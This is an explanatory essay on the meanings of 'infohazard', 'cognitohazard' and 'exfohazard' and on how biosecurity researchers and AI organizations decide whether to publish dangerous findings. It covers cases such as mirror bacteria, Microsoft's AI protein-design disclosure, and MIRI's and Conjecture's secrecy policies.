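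Some LessWrong users adopted "exfohazard." The LessWrong wiki lists two posts by Thane Ruthenis under information hazards, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (December 2022) and *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (December 2023). One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post reported using the word a lot, and also wanted a term for ideas that are less dangerous than Roko's basilisk is supposed to be but can still distress an unprepared reader. Under Ray's scheme, those ideas would be cognitohazards.

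The reference pages mostly use "infohazard" in the broad sense. The LessWrong wiki entry, last edited in February 2024, does this, as does the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A comment on the EA Forum post *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, which favors talking openly about the risk of suffering on a vast scale, also seems to use the word for something risky to publicize. But *Information hazards*, a page on a small wiki about memetics, separates the two words as the SCP glossary does.

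Wikipedia has been less consistent. A copy of its article *Information hazard*, from January 2025 or later, opens by treating "information hazard", "infohazard" and "cognitohazard" as synonyms, which leaves no room for Ray's distinction. A later version drops "cognitohazard" from that sentence. Both versions also credit Bostrom with dividing information hazards into two major categories: information that a bad actor uses to hurt others, and information that unintentionally harms the person who learns it. This division does not appear in Bostrom's paper and is much closer to Ray's, so some Wikipedia readers may learn her distinction as Bostrom's.

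Evidence about usage in 2025 and 2026 is limited. Apart from Wikipedia, nearly all these examples are older or undated, and they come from a few websites with overlapping readers. They suggest that "infohazard" has kept its broad meaning on those sites and that neither "cognitohazard" nor "exfohazard" has become standard. They don't show how biosecurity journals or AI companies use the words today.

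## What the distinction changes when deciding whether to publish

Ray's comment on *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* mentions that the two kinds of hazard have different implications, which matter when deciding whether to publish. Her 2020 post gives no policy on publication, but one implication follows from its definitions. People can usually decide for themselves whether to hear information that endangers only them, but their consent isn't enough when the information endangers others, who haven't agreed to the risk.

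Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, can take a test that shows whether they will develop it too. Some people want to know and others don't, so a doctor can explain what the test would reveal and let them choose. This procedure would not work for the household nuclear weapon described earlier, because a selfish recipient would consent to learning something that endangers others.

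| Remedy | If the knower is at risk | If other people are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Lets people stay away, provided the warning doesn't give the information away | May attract the people most likely to misuse it |
| **The hearer's consent** | Usually enough for an informed adult | Irrelevant to the possible victims |
| **Limited access** | Protects outsiders, but those with access still suffer the harm | Works if the people with access are trustworthy and careful |
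| **Partial publication** | Can leave out the part that hurts, such as a film's ending | Can leave out methods or data, unless readers can work them out |
| **Not doing the work** | Seldom necessary, since people can decline to learn the result | Leaves nothing to leak, though someone else may do the same work |

Consent has limits even for cognitohazards. Few people would give a suicidal person an easy method just because he asked for it, and the children who fell ill watching *Pokémon* couldn't consent to a risk they didn't know about. Some information also endangers both the knower and others, as an extremist manual might, and a reader can consent only to the risk to himself.

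Someone who confuses the two kinds can make mistakes in either direction. A biologist who thinks an infohazard is something that harms the reader might decide a paper is safe because reading it didn't hurt him, even though it would help someone build a weapon. Or he might put a warning at the top, which protects nobody and tells an attacker which paper to read. Someone who thinks every infohazard is a public danger might keep a diagnosis from a patient who wants it, or delete a frightening argument along with the replies that would have reassured people.

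### What biosecurity researchers recommend

Biosecurity researchers nearly always deal with danger to others, so their advice concerns the right-hand column of the table. Lewis and colleagues think it is a mistake to picture the choice as a single scale from openness to secrecy, because both can backfire. They would rather scientists judge the danger before doing the work, compare how much the results would help good and bad actors, and then disclose the results in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

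Lewis and colleagues suggest judging the danger by how much a finding adds to what is already available. An attack may require several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to discover helps an attacker most. A piece is less dangerous if many of the others are still missing, but it can become more dangerous as technology gets cheaper. They also recommend caution when scientists are unsure how dangerous something is, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

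Whether to publish an easy discovery also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few sophisticated states, hiding it achieves little, because they probably know it already or soon will. If they are numerous and unskilled, most of them may never make the discovery themselves, so "anyone could have worked that out" is a weaker argument for publishing.

Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013 in which secrecy probably did harm. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize, and a journal let them publish without the gene sequence. Withholding it seemed responsible but limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the toxin's novelty and its resistance to antitoxins. The researchers had withheld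 the sequence partly because of a danger that colleagues with access to it might have ruled out sooner.

In other cases, either choice helps some threat. In 2011, two research groups made an avian flu virus more transmissible between mammals, and the US biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, though it later reversed its position. Publishing might help someone misuse the work, but withholding it might leave health officials less able to spot a dangerous natural strain. Lewis and colleagues therefore suggest counting nature as a bad actor. They prefer measures between full openness and full secrecy, such as checking who receives the information or not pointing out how someone could misuse it.

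Esvelt puts more weight on acting early. Scientists keep their plans to themselves for fear that rivals will publish first, so experts tend to discuss safety only after a hazardous result is out. He wants colleagues to review certain experiments in advance, and he thinks they could have suggested safer ways to get the benefits of the horsepox work. The review could be public in some fields but should be confidential in those where even the plan might be hazardous.

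His work on gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations, is an example. Before publishing, he and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly, is easy to detect and can be overwritten. The experts also agreed that people deserve a say in changes to a shared environment. He and his colleagues therefore published, and argued for openness in later research.

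Esvelt also recommends care with information that is already public. When he writes about hazards that anyone can find online, he leaves out the citations because he thinks each link makes the dangerous details a little easier to find. This care would make little sense for most cognitohazards, because a reader who follows a clearly labeled link has chosen to take the risk. He also wants companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make some published information less useful to an attacker without withdrawing it.

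*Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, a response to the same experiment, goes further and argues that scientists should not do work that could increase the risk of a pandemic unless it has a clear benefit. Showing that something dangerous is possible would not count as a benefit. Otherwise a scientist could justify creating a new risk by saying the work proves the risk exists.

### The unilateralist's curse

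Esvelt observes that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release a technological hazard permanently. This is an example of what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, so the group acts too often even if everyone means well.

Suppose ten laboratories have independently made the same discovery, and publishing it would have a true value of −10. Each laboratory estimates that value without bias, but with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10. Each then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive. The chance that at least one of the ten does so, and publishes, is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82%. If they pooled their estimates and published only when the average was positive, the chance would fall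 to about 0.08%. Real laboratories share assumptions, so their errors are correlated and both figures would move toward 16%, but consulting the others would still help.

The unilateralist's curse applies much less to cognitohazards. If ten people each decide whether to read a spoiler, anyone who misjudges spoils the film only for themselves.

Letting anyone in the group forbid publication counters the curse but creates the reverse problem. Whoever most overestimates the danger then makes the decision, and a large group will suppress nearly everything that is at all doubtful.

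### When "info hazard" ends the discussion

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain of a very similar veto in *Bioinfohazards* (2019), a LessWrong post that Ray edited and that came out some months before her own. They write that calling out "Info hazard!" shuts down discussion by fiat, and that the person who does it can decline to explain because the explanation might also be hazardous. They saw people in the effective altruism movement do this even when the information was already available.

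Their remedy is to compare the risks of sharing with the risks of secrecy. On the sharing side, they distinguish general ideas from details of how to carry them out, and malicious people from careless ones, who can cause harm without a bad motive. In one invented example, a researcher publishes a warning about a possible attack but leaves out the methods, and a second researcher, who also wants to prevent harm, works out the methods and publishes them. In a real case from 1997, New Zealand's government refused to approve a rabbit disease for pest control, and the authorities believe that farmers then smuggled it in and released it. Harmless information can also become dangerous as technology improves, and people who first hear a good idea presented badly may dismiss it when they later hear it presented well.

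Secrecy can also harm people. Laboratories may keep working with an organism without proper precautions because nobody told them how dangerous it is. Workers who each see one step of a process may not realize what they are making. Talented students may avoid a field that looks empty, and attempts to suppress information may draw attention to it. Crawford and colleagues also describe a case in which talking about research probably made it safer. In 1972, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory told other students about a plan to use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Robert Pollack then warned Berg about dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through.

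Ray's distinction addresses only part of their complaint. Someone who stops a discussion of pathogens by calling it an infohazard may be using the word correctly, in Bostrom's sense. But the listeners can ask who would be harmed, and the answer seldom reveals anything dangerous. If they are the ones at risk, they can decide for themselves whether to continue. If the risk is to the public, they can ask whether the information is already available and whether a smaller audience would be safe.

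By 2023, some people working on biosecurity within effective altruism were describing similar trouble. Senior people had different thresholds for what counted as an infohazard, and newcomers had no good way to learn them, since explaining why something was too dangerous to discuss might spread the dangerous information. Some newcomers kept to a few approved topics, such as protective equipment. Others deferred to senior colleagues whose reasons they had never heard. Proposed remedies included a manual, a closed forum and a hotline people could text to ask whether something was safe to discuss. A grantmaker in the field replied that some of the silence had other causes, including the time needed to write things up and concern about relations with donors. These were personal accounts, so they don't show how common the problem was.

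The Meselson Center at RAND, a US policy research organization, has since written a procedure for its own findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) adopts Bostrom's broad definition of "information hazard" but focuses on hazards with serious consequences for the public. Researchers fill in one form before a project begins and a longer one within its first eight weeks or by its midpoint, whichever comes first, then repeat both at the end, before publication. They rate likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5. A project rated 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, would go ahead, but the center would publish its results without the methods or sensitive data. In extreme cases, the center would halt the work.

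The ratings help two reviewers see where they disagree, but the ratings are crude. The framework includes a warning that chances of 0.01% and 1% can fall into the same category, although the expected harm from the same catastrophe differs by a factor of 100. The center's leaders make the final decision, even when they consult outside experts. This is quicker than going to a regulator, but it does not reduce the worry about self-interested secrecy.

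### Two recent decisions

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), warned that such organisms could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm. The 38 included Esvelt and researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

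The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* acknowledges that a warning of this kind draws attention to the danger. Its authors decided to publish because well-meaning scientists were already working toward mirror life and would probably continue if nobody objected. They also reasoned that people with bad intentions could not make it in the near term without help from many skilled scientists, so the warning gave such people little they could use and might stop funders and scientists from unwittingly helping them. They wanted the discussion to begin while the technical barriers were still high.

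This is close to the comparison Lewis and colleagues recommend, and here it favors openness because the people most likely to cause the harm would want to avoid it. The early results fit that reasoning. In Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, written before a June 2025 conference, two of the authors reported that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had also signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Stopping may have been fairly easy, since the technology was at least a decade away and few careers depended on it.

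Microsoft chose more restricted publication in 2025. Its researchers had found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that escaped DNA synthesis companies' screening. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked on the problem confidentially with those companies and others for ten months, and delayed disclosure until improved screening was widely used. They took the approach from computer security, where people who discover a flaw often keep it quiet until a fix is available.

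The journal *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), an MIT student newspaper. Readers need to be able to reproduce a result to check it properly, but here a full description might also have helped an attacker. The solution was to publish the paper and entrust the sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with nondisclosure terms. The material is in several tiers by how dangerous it is, and the nonprofit can release it more widely if the danger declines.

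Microsoft calls this managing an "information hazard", in the broad sense. The applicants' consent matters here only because they agree to restrictions that protect other people. Controlled access may still fail if an approved researcher is careless, and it burdens honest scientists whom the committee doesn't know. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes similar limits for a narrow set of pathogen data that could be especially useful for misusing AI. It would keep data open in almost all other areas and have governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

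### Dangerous knowledge about AI

A paper that explains how to build a more capable AI program poses what Bostrom calls a "development hazard", a risk that comes from progress in a field of knowledge. Most worries about publishing AI research fall outside his separate category of "artificial intelligence hazard", which he lists among the risks from information technology systems and which covers the harm a program might do because of its own cognitive abilities. The paper could eventually lead to a dangerous AI system, so the first hazard may produce the second, but a journal editor can act only on the paper.

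Development hazards of this kind are usually not cognitohazards. An engineer who learns how to train a better model may get a promotion, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, it could harm everyone.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that some of its work might speed up the development of powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. At the end of 2020, it reported that the research program behind the policy had largely failed, and by 2024 it had made public communication and policy its priorities. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published an internal "infohazard policy" in July 2022 that classed information as secret, private or public, also to prevent leaks that would speed up AI. In early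 2023, it turned to a different research program, called cognitive emulation. Both organizations feared harm to the public, so both used the broad sense of "infohazard".

The reasons for publishing the mirror-life warning don't all apply to AI. Scientists had little to lose by giving up mirror bacteria, whereas an AI company can make a great deal of money from a more capable model. Warning the company that an advance is dangerous also reveals that the advance works, which is an argument for secrecy. But AI companies are also sophisticated, and by the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues, they may soon rediscover any easy idea on their own. Withholding such an idea might then delay them very little while keeping it from independent safety researchers, who have fewer people and less computing power.

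Who is speaking also matters. Researchers have probably already proposed many of the ideas that will turn out to be important in AI, without attracting much notice. An unknown person who repeats one of them may do no harm, even if the idea is right, but a famous researcher who endorses it might start a race to try it. The researcher could avoid this attention hazard by saying nothing, and nobody would have to remove the original paper.

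The strongest argument for openness in AI safety is probably that researchers make mistakes. An institute that keeps its results secret has only its own staff to check whether they are correct and whether they are dangerous. The botulinum researchers were wrong about their toxin, and other laboratories could show this only after they received samples. When full publication of AI research seems too risky, a small group of trusted outside reviewers would be a reasonable compromise, though they would need to be independent enough to say that a supposedly dangerous idea doesn't work.
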